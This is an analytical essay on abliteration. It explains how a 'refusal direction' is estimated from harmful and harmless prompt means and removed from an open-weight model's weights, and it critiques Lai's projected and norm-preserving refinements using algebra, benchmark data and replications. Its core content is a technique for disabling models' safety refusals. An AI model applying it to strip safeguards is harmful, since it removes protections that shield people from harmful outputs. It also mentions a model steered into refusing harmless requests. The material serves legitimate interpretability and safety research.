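# Projected and Norm-Preserving Variants of Refusal-Direction Orthogonalization

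## The refusal direction and the weight edit that removes it

Abliteration is a way to stop an open-weight chat model, one whose parameters anyone can download, from refusing requests by editing its parameters directly, without further training. Developers train chat models to answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. In many models, refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes while processing text. Anyone with the parameters can estimate that direction from a few hundred prompts and then edit the parameters so that the model mostly stops producing it. Edited models sometimes get worse at tasks unrelated to refusal. In October and November 2025, Jim Lai published two refinements meant to reduce this damage, *Projected Abliteration* and *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration*, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.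 Both modify an earlier edit from 2024, and understanding them requires some linear algebra and some knowledge of how a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes information between its layers.

### The residual stream and the matrices that write to it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, often thousands of numbers long, that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any point, it is the sum of the token's initial vector (its embedding) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron)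 part, which works on each token separately. Each part reads the stream through one linear map and writes to it through another.

Abliteration edits writing matrices, the weight matrices whose output is added to the residual stream. These are the attention output projections and the MLP down-projections. A writing matrix W has d rows and k columns, where d is the length of the residual stream vector and k is the length of the vector t that the layer computes just before applying W. The layer then adds Wt to the residual stream.

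Wt can be read by columns or by rows. Each column of W is a fixed vector in the space of the residual stream, and Wt is the sum of these columns weighted by the entries of t. In an MLP, column j is what neuron j adds to the stream when it fires. In the row view, the dot product of row i with t is the number added to coordinate i of the stream. The original edit is easiest to understand through columns, while Lai's second refinement works on rows.

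Before a layer reads the stream, most recent models normalise it. The usual method is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper form of an older normalisation. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) gives Llama, Meta's model family, as an example of its use. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain:

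RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

With every gain equal to one, the normalized vector always lies on a sphere of radius √d. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the gains stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid centred at the origin. Doubling the whole residual stream therefore doesn't change the next layer's input, which depends only on the stream's direction. But doubling only one layer's contribution changes the direction of the sum, and so changes the next layer's input. The gains are constants, so for most purposes one can fold them into the matrix that reads the stream and ignore them.

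### Refusal as a difference of means

The refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the few template tokens that stand between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply. Averaging over each set gives a harmful mean μ_H and a harmless mean μ_A, and the refusal direction is their difference, scaled to length one:

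r = (μ_H − μ_A) / ‖μ_H − μ_A‖

This procedure, called difference-in-means, yields one candidate direction for each layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate whose removal best suppressed refusal on a separate validation set. They also required that adding the candidate could induce refusal and that removing it barely changed the model's behavior on harmless prompts. They measured this change by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention (zero means no change), and rejected any candidate that reached 0.1. Their later finding of little collateral damage therefore applies to directions already screened for low damage.

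They then intervened on the running model in two ways. At every layer and token, directional ablation replaces the residual-stream vector x with x − r(r·x), which sets the component along r to zero. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, and ablation sharply reduced these refusals. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety classifier labeled safe fell from 97% to 15%. Activation addition tests the opposite effect by adding the unscaled difference μ_H − μ_A at the layer it came from. This made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

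We can say that one direction mediates refusal in these models because removing it mostly disables refusal and adding it produces refusal. These two results don't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name, and that their method of finding it is probably not the best one.

### Plain orthogonalization

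Ablation at run time requires a hook into the model at every step. Arditi and colleagues showed that a permanent change to the weights can do the same job. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, and with r of length one, the edit is

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

The row vector rᵀW lists the dot product of r with each column of W. Multiplying it by r turns each dot product back into a vector along r, and the subtraction removes that vector from its column. If w is a column of W, the new column is w′ = w − r(r·w). Its dot product with r is

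r·w′ = r·w − (r·r)(r·w) = 0

because r·r = 1. Every column of W′ is therefore orthogonal to r, and so is every weighted sum of columns, which covers everything the matrix can write. No input t can make the edited matrix add anything along r.

For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and the matrix has columns (0, 5) and (1, 0), the columns' dot products with r are 4 and 0.6. Subtracting 4r from the first column and 0.6r from the second gives (−2.4, 1.8) and (0.64, −0.48), which are both orthogonal to r.

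The weight edit and run-time ablation give identical results only under certain conditions. In the proof by Arditi and colleagues, the stream before a given layer is x and contains nothing along r. The layer adds Wt. Ablating the sum then gives

(x + Wt) − r rᵀ(x + Wt) = x + (W − r rᵀW)t = x + W′t

since rᵀx = 0. The argument goes through layer by layer, but it needs that starting assumption at each one. Somebody must therefore edit every source of the stream against the same r: the token embeddings, the positional embeddings if the model has them, all the attention and MLP writing matrices, and any output biases. An edit that skips the embeddings or some of the layers leaves whatever those parts write along r sitting in the stream, where later layers can read it. The equation also assumes that Wt joins the stream directly. Some models use output normalisation, which passes a layer's output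 through a normalisation with its own gains first, and unequal gains can tilt a vector that was orthogonal to r so that it no longer is.

Practical abliteration often falls short of these conditions. In *Projected Abliteration*, for example, Lai edited a span of layers in Google's Gemma 3 12B using directions measured at two depths. The run-time results from 2024 suggest what such partial edits do, but do not establish it.

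### The damage

In the original measurements, the edit appeared to do little harm to general performance. Arditi and colleagues compared each of the 13 models before and after the edit on six standard benchmarks, and most differences were too small to tell from noise. The main exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that take several steps, fell from 48.1% to 41.8%. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues attribute this to TruthfulQA's questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which a model that has lost its refusals might well answer differently. That is plausible, but the lower scores are still a side effect of the edit.

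*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) applied run-time ablation to four newer reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but less reliably than in the older chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically dropped by 5 to 30% of their original value.

In *Projected Abliteration*, Lai gives as motivation a performance drop that Maxime Labonne had noted in 2024, before the reasoning-model results or any broad comparison of tools. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), published in December 2025 after both refinements were out, tested four publicly available tools, Heretic, DECCP, ErisForge and FailSpy's abliterator, on 16 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the comparison covers only whether a tool runs on a given model. Benchmark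 scores with an unedited baseline exist for three models and three tools. The GSM8K results are below, with the change in percentage points after each tool.

| Model | Unedited score | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.58% | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.52% | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.89% | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

The extremes, +1.51 and −18.81, both come from Yi-1.5-9B. Each GSM8K score has a 95% margin of roughly 2.5 points, so the gain is within sampling error, but the loss is far outside it. On the other two benchmarks, which test factual knowledge and common sense, no tool lowered any of the three models' scores by more than about 1.6 points. Multi-step arithmetic may be easier to disrupt because one wrong intermediate step spoils the answer. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may also rely on some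 of the same internal mechanisms. But two of the three tools had little effect on Yi's arithmetic, so Heretic's specific edit must account for much of the loss.

Heretic automatically searches for settings that lower refusals while keeping KL divergence small, as measured on the first token of replies to harmless prompts. In Young's data, this divergence poorly predicts how much a model's arithmetic suffers. DeepSeek-7B had the lowest divergence of the eight models edited with Heretic, 0.043, but lost 4.47 points on GSM8K, while Mistral-7B had a divergence of 0.317 and lost almost nothing.

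We can't tell from these results whether Lai's refinements work. Young describes DECCP as offering a projected and a norm-preserving option, but ran every tool at its default settings and does not report whether either option was on. The tools also differ in which layers they edit, how strongly they edit them, and how they pick the direction, and each result comes from a single run. The main results give refusal counts only for Heretic, so DECCP and ErisForge may have preserved arithmetic ability partly by removing less refusal. A proper test would keep the tool, model and layers the same and switch one refinement on and off.

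Young's figures do show that an edit aimed at refusal can do serious harm elsewhere, and the algebra points to two possible causes. One is overlap between r and ordinary activations. Ablation sets the component along r to zero for every prompt, including harmless ones, whose activations may already have a nonzero component along r. If the harmless mean μ_A has a dot product of a with r, full ablation moves the average harmless activation by a distance |a|. Normalisation then enlarges the remaining components, so an activation with a cosine of 0.3 to r comes out of RMSNorm with all its other components about 5% larger than they would be without ablation. In Gemma 3 12B, Lai found a negative cosine between the refusal direction and the harmless mean, and the October refinement subtracts the part of r that lies along that mean before making the edit.

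The other possible cause of lost capability is the change in the size of the weights. Removing a component from a column can only shorten it. In the two-coordinate example, the column lengths go from 5 and 1 to 3 and 0.8. Rows can grow or shrink, and in that matrix the first row grows from length 1 to about 2.5 while the second shrinks from 5 to about 1.9. With thousands of coordinates, most rows change far less, but they still change unevenly, and RMSNorm can't undo this. Zhang and Sennrich show that the normalisation cancels a rescaling of a whole matrix only when it acts directly on that matrix's output, and that it does not cancel a rescaling of individual weight vectors. Even uniformly shrinking one matrix that writes to the residual stream would change how much its layer contributes relative to the others. Young names changed row magnitudes as a possible source of lost capability, and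 Lai's November refinement rescales each edited row to its original length.

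## Removing only the part orthogonal to the harmless mean

The October refinement keeps the weight edit as it was and changes the direction that the edit removes. Write a for the harmless mean scaled to length one, a = μ_A / ‖μ_A‖. The dot product r·a measures how much of the refusal direction r lies along a, and subtracting that part gives the projected direction:

r_proj = r − (r·a)a

Nothing along the harmless mean survives the subtraction:

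r_proj·a = r·a − (r·a)(a·a) = 0

The subtraction also shortens the vector to √(1 − (r·a)²), so it has to be scaled back to length one before the weight edit. If p is the rescaled vector, the edit becomes W′ = W − p pᵀW. By the same proof as for plain orthogonalization, the edited matrix's output has no component along p. The edit doesn't change the output's component along a.

In *Projected Abliteration*, Lai describes r_proj as the refusal direction minus an unwanted part. A little algebra gives a simpler description. Write D for the distance between the two means, ‖μ_H − μ_A‖, so that Dr = μ_H − μ_A. Then

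D r_proj = (μ_H − μ_A) − [(μ_H − μ_A)·a]a = μ_H − (μ_H·a)a

The harmless mean is a multiple of a, so removing the component of r along a removes the harmless mean entirely. The remainder, p, is the part of the harmful mean orthogonal to the harmless mean. It depends only on the direction of the harmless mean, while r also depends on its length. If the harmless mean doubled in length and the harmful mean stayed the same, r would turn toward −a, but p would not change.

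### Three edits on the same two means

Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates, with a harmless mean of (4, 0) and a harmful mean of (3, 2). The harmful mean minus the harmless mean is (−1, 2), so r = (−1, 2)/√5, or about (−0.45, 0.89). The harmless mean lies along the first axis, so a = (1, 0) and r·a is about −0.45. Subtracting (r·a)a from r leaves about (0, 0.89), and rescaling to unit length gives p = (0, 1).

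Plain ablation replaces x with x − r(r·x). For the harmless mean, r·x = −4/√5, and the result is (4, 0) + 0.8 × (−1, 2) = (3.2, 1.6). For the harmful mean, r·x = 1/√5, and the result is (3, 2) − 0.2 × (−1, 2), which is also (3.2, 1.6). The results are the same because the means differ only along r and the edit removes everything along r. This is the point closest to the origin on the line through both means. If the means had the same length, it would be their midpoint. Here it is much nearer the harmful mean, so the harmless mean moves about 1.79 and the harmful mean only about 0.45, even though the edit is meant to change how the model handles harmful prompts.

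Projected ablation removes everything along p, which here means setting the second coordinate to zero. The harmless mean stays at (4, 0), and the harmful mean goes from (3, 2) to (3, 0). The two results point the same way but have different lengths. RMSNorm discards length, so a layer would get the same input from either one. The difference in length can still matter because later layers add their outputs to a vector of length 3 in one case and 4 in the other.

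Another repair for the same problem came before Lai's. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, object that setting a component to zero treats the origin as the place where a behavior is absent. Typical activations are often far from the origin, and nothing guarantees that a value of zero along r means "no refusal". They measure displacement from a reference point instead, and for refusal they use the harmless mean. Their method, affine concept editing, removes the component along r and then puts back the amount that the harmless mean has:

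x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·μ_A)

In the example, the restored term is (0.8, −1.6), so both means end up at (4, 0). The full method also adds the term α(μ_H − μ_A). Setting α to 0 gives the formula above, and setting it to 1 moves both means to the harmful mean, which should make the model refuse everything.

Marshall and colleagues tried the affine edit on ten models, including Llama 3 70B, by changing the activations at a single layer near the middle of each. They mostly compared it with activation addition, which they found gave less precise control. The most striking contrast with plain ablation was in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, where ablation produced strings of digits and word fragments while the affine edit produced readable text. After inspecting the activations, they concluded that ablation alone was too strong an intervention in this model, though not in Llama 2. This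 can happen because ablation moves ordinary activations further when the harmless mean has a larger component along r.

Editing the entries of a writing matrix can't reproduce the affine method, because that method adds back a constant, which requires a bias vector. Projection needs no bias, since the harmless mean has no component along p to restore.

Keeping the harmless mean fixed doesn't keep each harmless activation fixed. Suppose four harmless prompts have the activations (4, 1), (4, −1), (5, 0) and (3, 0), which average to (4, 0). The three edits move them as follows.

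| Activation | Plain ablation | Projected ablation | Affine edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mean (4, 0) | (3.2, 1.6) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Harmful mean (3, 2) | (3.2, 1.6) | (3, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Harmless prompt (4, 1) | (3.6, 1.8) | (4, 0) | (4.4, 0.2) |
| Harmless prompt (4, −1) | (2.8, 1.4) | (4, 0) | (3.6, −0.2) |
| Harmless prompt (5, 0) | (4, 2) | (5, 0) | (4.8, 0.4) |
| Harmless prompt (3, 0) | (2.4, 1.2) | (3, 0) | (3.2, −0.4) |

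Projected ablation protects everything along a, for every prompt, and erases everything along p. The prompts (4, 1) and (4, −1) become identical, so if the second coordinate also told the model something useful, such as whether a question was about chemistry, that information has gone. The affine edit protects the harmless average but disturbs all four prompts around it, because r has a part along each axis. (Later methods try to protect several directions at once.)

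The affine edit also differs from projected ablation in that it removes the whole difference between the harmful and harmless means. Projected ablation leaves the part along a, where the harmful mean has a component of 3 and the harmless mean has a component of 4. If the model's refusals depend partly on that remaining difference, projected ablation won't remove them completely.

All of this describes ablation of the residual stream. A weight edit is equivalent only if it covers every source that writes to the stream, and a partial edit can move even the harmless mean. The mean at a given layer is a sum of contributions from the embeddings and all earlier layers. The vector p is orthogonal to that sum but needn't be orthogonal to each contribution. Suppose that on harmless prompts the early layers write an average of +1 along p and the middle layers write −1, so the two cancel in the original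 model. Editing only the middle layers removes the −1 and leaves the +1. Lai's edits skipped the early layers of Gemma 3 12B, so the guarantee that the harmless mean stays fixed was only approximate for that model.

### Lai's argument and Weidmann's objections

Lai says he doesn't know what the part of r along the harmless mean represents. He suggests it could be an unimportant difference in how the model represents helpfulness in the two contexts, something refusal needs, or noise from using a finite set of prompts. He thinks the orthogonal part is more likely to be specific to refusal, but says we can't be certain in advance that it is the complete refusal direction.

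In Gemma 3 12B, after clipping extreme activation values, he found that the refusal direction had a positive cosine with the harmful mean and a negative cosine with the harmless mean at the layers he measured. He concludes that refusal in this model combines a push toward refusal with a push away from compliance, rather than being a single direction. An edit that aims for compliance should leave the model's existing representation of compliance alone, because the developers have presumably trained that representation to work well and disturbing it would probably make the model worse.

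I don't think the negative cosine supports the claim about two pushes. The dot product r·μ_A is negative whenever μ_H·μ_A is less than ‖μ_A‖², and r·μ_H is positive whenever μ_H·μ_A is less than ‖μ_H‖². Any two vectors of equal length that point in different directions satisfy both conditions. For example, if the average activations for football and cooking questions were about equally long, subtracting the cooking average from the football average would give a vector with a positive cosine with football and a negative one with cooking. That wouldn't be evidence that the model contains a separate push away from cooking. The size of the cosine would be more informative, since it determines how far plain ablation moves the harmless mean, but Lai reports only the sign.

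Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, raised a different problem in the comments under the October post. He pointed out that instruction training pairs harmless prompts with compliant answers and harmful prompts with refusals, and never includes a non-compliant answer that isn't also a refusal. Non-compliance and refusal always occur together in this data, so it is hard to see why training would produce separate directions for them. He also thought Lai had the logic backwards. If the component pushes the model away from compliance, removing it should move the model toward compliance, which is the purpose of abliteration.

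Weidmann had also tried swapping a direction essentially equivalent to Lai's into Heretic, but the automatic search then produced slightly worse combined scores for refusals and KL divergence. He gave no figures and added that this didn't make the idea wrong in general.

Lai replied by considering harmless prompts instead of harmful ones. The edit is permanent, so it also affects the model's responses to ordinary questions. There, subtracting a push away from the harmless direction moves the model out of a state that instruction tuning had already optimized. Lai saw no reason to change that state, and wondered whether doing so might cause "overcompliance", which might in turn lead to hallucination.

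This argument is better than the one in the post, and it doesn't need two separate mechanisms. When r·μ_A is negative, setting the component along r to zero adds a positive multiple of r to the average harmless activation. In the worked example, plain ablation moves the harmless mean 80% of the way to the harmful mean. Weidmann's objection about training is a good one against Lai's theory of refusal, but it doesn't apply to this argument, which is only about how far ordinary activations move. The suggestion about overcompliance is much weaker. Lai offered it as a question, and moving toward the harmful mean doesn't seem likely to cause too much compliance.

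Weidmann's scores are only weak evidence against the projection. A search that can freely adjust the strength and location of the edit may find settings at which the plain direction does little harm, which would hide part of any advantage. His tool, Heretic, later adopted the method, first as an option together with the restoration of row lengths. Announcing this on Reddit as -p-e-w-, Weidmann wrote that the combination "can improve the quality of the resulting model in many cases". *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) lists projection among the defaults for direction-based edits in Heretic 2.0, although the tool's overall default is now an optimization method that uses no refusal direction. Adoption is weak evidence that projection helps, since the default combines both of Lai's refinements. Young calls the published evidence for them thin and notes that most of the documentation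 is in blog posts.

### A comparison at the last layer

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, tested essentially the same projection under more controlled conditions. They compared plain ablation, projected ablation (which they call centered ablation) and the affine edit on eight chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The conditions differed only in how they treated the direction and its reference point. Their formula differs from Lai's only in scaling every activation to the same size before averaging, so that prompts with large activations don't dominate the harmless mean.

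They intervened only on the residual stream after the last layer, while the model was running. At that point the stream passes through one more normalization and one more matrix, which together turn it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. RMSNorm ignores the length of its input and the matrix is linear, so one can work out exactly what ablation does to the scores. Up to a common positive factor, which doesn't change the ranking, removing a direction u subtracts

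√d · cos(x, u) · f

from the list of scores. Here f is a fixed list of numbers, one per token, that depends only on u and the model's weights. The edit therefore nudges the same tokens every time, and the cosine between the stream and u sets the size of the nudge.

In the three models where Dang and Ngo checked this, the average harmless activation at the last layer had a cosine of 0.83 to 0.99 with the average of all activations. If most activations cluster around a, then most of them have a cosine with r close to r·a, and editing with plain r constantly shifts the scores on ordinary prompts. With p, the average shift on harmless prompts is about zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, switching from r to p changed the average cosine on harmless prompts from −0.28 to 0.00, and on harmful prompts from 0.32 to 0.58. In the two-coordinate example, the harmless mean similarly goes from −0.45 to 0 and the harmful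 mean from 0.12 to 0.55. Because r is a unit vector with a component along a, less of its length lies along whatever separates the two classes.

Projection's effect on the models' answers depended on the overlap, the absolute value of r·a. To measure side effects, Dang and Ngo compared each answer to a harmless prompt with the unedited model's answer and counted it as rewritten if the two texts were less than 50% similar. In the four models with an overlap above 0.3, projection left 12 to 40 percentage points more harmless answers intact than plain ablation did. In the four with an overlap below 0.13, the difference was at most 5 points. Across the eight models, the overlap and the size of this benefit had a rank correlation of 0.98.

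Projection also raised compliance with harmful requests from 33.6% to 62.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 10.3% to 56.7% in Llama 3.2 3B. In the other six models, compliance changed by no more than 2.6 points. Plain ablation made Gemma 2 9B collapse into repetition on half of the prompts. Projection cut that to 1%, but the model complied with only about 14% of harmful requests under either method. It usually no longer opened with a refusal, and then often explained a sentence later why the request was harmful.

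As measured by the main judge, the affine edit removed refusals at least as well as projection, and significantly better in three models. But in the three models with the greatest overlap, the share of harmless answers it rewrote was 39 to 46 percentage points higher than with projection. The prompt (5, 0) in the table above shows why. The affine edit corrects for the average position of harmless activations along a, but its effect still depends on how far an individual prompt lies from that average, whereas position along a doesn't affect projection.

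These results support Lai's reply to Weidmann. When the harmless mean has a large component along r, plain ablation disturbs ordinary answers, and projecting that component out prevents much of the disturbance. Weidmann's disappointing result is also less surprising, because a model whose harmless mean overlaps little with r would gain almost nothing from projection. But the changed answers aren't necessarily worse. When a judge model compared edited and unedited answers, its net preference was within 10 points of zero in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and method, and multiple-choice scores barely changed under any of the edits. Dang and Ngo also make no claim about edits in the middle of a network, where later layers process the changed residual stream, and Lai edited the weights of middle layers.

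### Biprojection

Lai measures a refusal direction at every layer but uses only some of them in the edit. He picks the measurements from a few layers where harmful and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart and applies each of them to a run of neighboring layers. The harmless mean changes from layer to layer, however, so a direction that is orthogonal to it at one layer generally isn't at another. After the October post, Lai added a second projection to deal with this. If b is the harmless mean of the layer being edited, scaled to length one, the new direction is

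q = p − (p·b)b, rescaled to length one

He called the result biprojected abliteration. In principle, the edit no longer disturbs the harmless mean of any layer it touches.

Take p = (0, 1) from the first layer and suppose a second layer has a harmless mean of (4, 3), which normalizes to b = (0.8, 0.6). Ablating p there would change the mean to (4, 0), rotating it by about 37 degrees. Biprojection first subtracts (p·b)b = 0.6b from p, giving (−0.48, 0.64), which rescales to q = (−0.6, 0.8). Because q is orthogonal to (4, 3), ablating q leaves the second layer's harmless mean unchanged.

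In the comments on the November post, Weidmann asked why one would expect refusal to mean the same thing throughout the network while the meaning of harmlessness is specific to each layer. One commenter compared refusal to a flag that one layer sets and all later layers can read, while the useful work on a harmless prompt changes from layer to layer. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody in the thread tested it. Lai replied that he had tried applying each layer's refusal direction to that same layer, and it removed refusals less effectively than using directions from a few well-chosen layers. He added that something deeper was going on that he hadn't been able to characterize.

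We therefore have a practical reason to borrow refusal directions, and a geometric reason to project a borrowed direction against the harmless mean of the layer that receives it. However, in *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration*, Lai reports that "some safety refusal came back" with biprojection, but doesn't say how much.

The algebra offers an explanation. Suppose an edited layer tries to write one unit along p, the direction measured elsewhere. The edit removes only the part along q, and since p·q = √(1 − (p·b)²), what gets through is

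p − (p·q)q = (p·b)b

The leftover lies along b, the direction biprojection is supposed to protect. But b overlaps with p, so the leftover has a component of (p·b)² along the original direction. In the example, this leaves 0.36 of every unit. An overlap of 0.3 would leave 0.09, and an overlap of 0.1 only 0.01. Lai doesn't report the overlaps in Gemma 3 12B, so we can't tell whether the remaining component was large enough to matter.

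Biprojection also lets one layer write along the direction removed from another, because each layer has its own q. Plain orthogonalization prevents this by removing the same direction from every matrix. I therefore expect some refusal to return under biprojection, even if no layer changes its behavior in response to the edit.

### Does self-repair explain the returned refusals?

Lai instead attributes the returned refusals to self-repair, a tendency of language models to compensate when one of their parts is disabled. He cites *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) and says that when one layer is ablated, the others restore approximately 70% of the original computation. Editing a single layer will therefore often fail, and the remedy is to edit many layers at once.

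McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the final token with that layer's output on a different prompt. This removed the layer's usual contribution but left a realistic vector in its place. They measured how much each remaining layer contributed directly to the score of the token that the intact model ranked highest.

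Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more than it had before. The late MLP layers, which tend to lower the leading token's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The MLP layers' share of the compensation grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of it.

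So the 70% refers to the score of a single token on factual questions after one whole layer is ablated, not to the original computation in general. McGrath and colleagues didn't ablate directions within the stream, and they list as an open question whether features also show a Hydra effect.

Later work makes it harder to apply the number to refusal. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the outputs of individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in several families of models. They used up to a million tokens of ordinary text of the kind the models had trained on. They found self-repair in many of the later layers, but the amount varied greatly by head and token. Sometimes there was hardly any, and sometimes replacing a head's output raised the correct token's score. They say that a rule like "late heads are 70% repaired"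 is plainly false.

Rushing and Nanda also traced a good part of the effect, possibly 30%, to normalization. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, and the final normalization then scales up everything that is left, even if later layers don't respond. Likewise, if abliteration removes most of the refusal signal and shortens the stream, normalization should slightly amplify whatever signal remains.

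Layers seem to partly cancel each other's output even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream in seven families of open-weight models. In five of them, including Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly against that of the layer before it, with an average cosine of around −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. This differs from self-repair, which is a response to damage. They didn't study refusal, but their results suggest that weakening one layer's output changes what the next layer writes.

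Even if self-repair is common, it doesn't easily explain what Lai saw. An edited matrix can't write along the direction removed from it, whatever its input, so compensation has to come from unedited layers or through other directions. Lai's October edit covered well over half of the layers in Gemma 3 12B, in both the attention and the MLP parts, and he says that the November edit covered the same span. He doesn't mention using fewer layers for the biprojected version in between. If he didn't use fewer, the unedited layers had the same opportunity to compensate under simple projection as under biprojection, so they can't explain why refusals returned only with biprojection. The two edits do differ in the leak through (p·b)b. Self-repair might make that leak worse, since the edited layers could now write more along b, but only if the leak already exists.

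Lai's other evidence for self-repair is that he needed to edit many layers to get rid of refusals. In October he had found that refusals persisted when he left the early layers alone, and that extending the edit to later layers improved the results. Self-repair would produce this pattern, but so would a simpler mechanism. Many layers may write along the refusal direction in the unedited model, so skipping some of them would leave their contribution in the residual stream.

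An experiment could separate these explanations by editing a group of layers and measuring how much the later, unedited layers write along the refusal direction, on the same harmful prompts, before and after the edit. If they write more after the edit, they are compensating. If they write the same amount, the refusals come from signal that the edit never removed. I know of no published experiment like this. Young mentions self-repair as a possible reason some newer models keep more of their refusals after the same kind of edit, but didn't measure it.

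Lai doesn't seem to have settled on self-repair at first. In the November post, right after reporting that refusals had come back, he turns to another remaining problem, the edit's effect on the lengths of the weight rows.

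## Restoring the length of each weight row

Plain orthogonalization subtracts rᵢ times the same vector, rᵀW, from each row i of a writing matrix. The subtraction is not scaled to the row's length, so one that barely alters a long row can greatly change a short one. In *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration*, Lai objects that this ignores the relative importance of neurons and has unpredictable effects on scale. His November edit splits each row into a length and a direction, removes refusal from the directions, and restores the original lengths. He later combined this edit with projection and named the result magnitude-preserving orthogonal ablation, or MPOA.

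### The algebra

Write mᵢ for the length of row i and uᵢ for the row divided by its length. If M is the diagonal matrix of the lengths and U is the matrix of unit rows, then W = MU. Let r be any direction of length one (Lai uses the biprojected direction). The edit first takes the dot product of r with each column of U, which gives the row vector

c = rᵀU = r₁u₁ + … + r_d u_d

It then subtracts rᵢc from each unit row. The resulting rows no longer have length one, so the edit divides each by its new length nᵢ and finally multiplies it by the original length mᵢ:

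new row i = (mᵢ / nᵢ)(uᵢ − rᵢc)

If N is the diagonal matrix of the nᵢ, the whole edit is

W_new = M N⁻¹ (I − r rᵀ) M⁻¹ W

Plain orthogonalization, W′ = (I − r rᵀ)W, applies the projection last, so the matrix's output has no component along r. Lai's formula applies two rescalings after the projection. These multiply different coordinates by different amounts, so a vector that was orthogonal to r may no longer be.

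If the matrix W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and r = (0.6, 0.8), then rᵀW is (1.8, 0.8). Plain orthogonalization subtracts 0.6 times this vector from the first row and 0.8 times it from the second, leaving (1.92, −0.48) and (−1.44, 0.36). Each column is now orthogonal to r. The row lengths have changed from 3 and 1 to 1.98 and 1.48, so the second row has grown by almost half. The first row has turned by 14 degrees and the second by 76.

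For the norm-preserving edit, the unit rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so c = (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 0.6c and 0.8c leaves (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), with lengths of 0.8 and 0.6. Rescaling these to length one gives (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), and multiplying by the original lengths gives

W_new = [[2.4, −1.8], [−0.8, 0.6]]

The rows have turned by 37 and 53 degrees, which is more even than before. But rᵀW_new is (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1.00, down from 1.97 in the original matrix. An input of length one can therefore still produce an output component of up to 1.00 along r, about half the original maximum.

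| | Original | Plain | Norm-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row lengths | 3, 1 | 1.98, 1.48 | 3, 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 3.16 | 2.47 | 3.16 |
| Most it can write along r | 1.97 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Column lengths | 3, 1 | 2.40, 0.60 | 2.53, 1.90 |
| Singular values | 3, 1 | 2.47, 0 | 3.16, 0 |
| Output length for input (0.6, 0.8) | 1.97 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Output length for input (0.8, −0.6) | 2.47 | 2.28 | 3.16 |

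The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. That sum equals the sum of the squared row lengths, so any edit that keeps the row lengths also keeps the Frobenius norm. Everything else in the table changes. The second column nearly doubles in length. The singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal input directions, change from 3 and 1 to 3.16 and 0. One input that used to produce an output of length 1.97 now produces an output of zero, and another produces a longer output than before.

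"Norm-preserving" is thus a statement about rows. It doesn't mean that the layer's output keeps its length.

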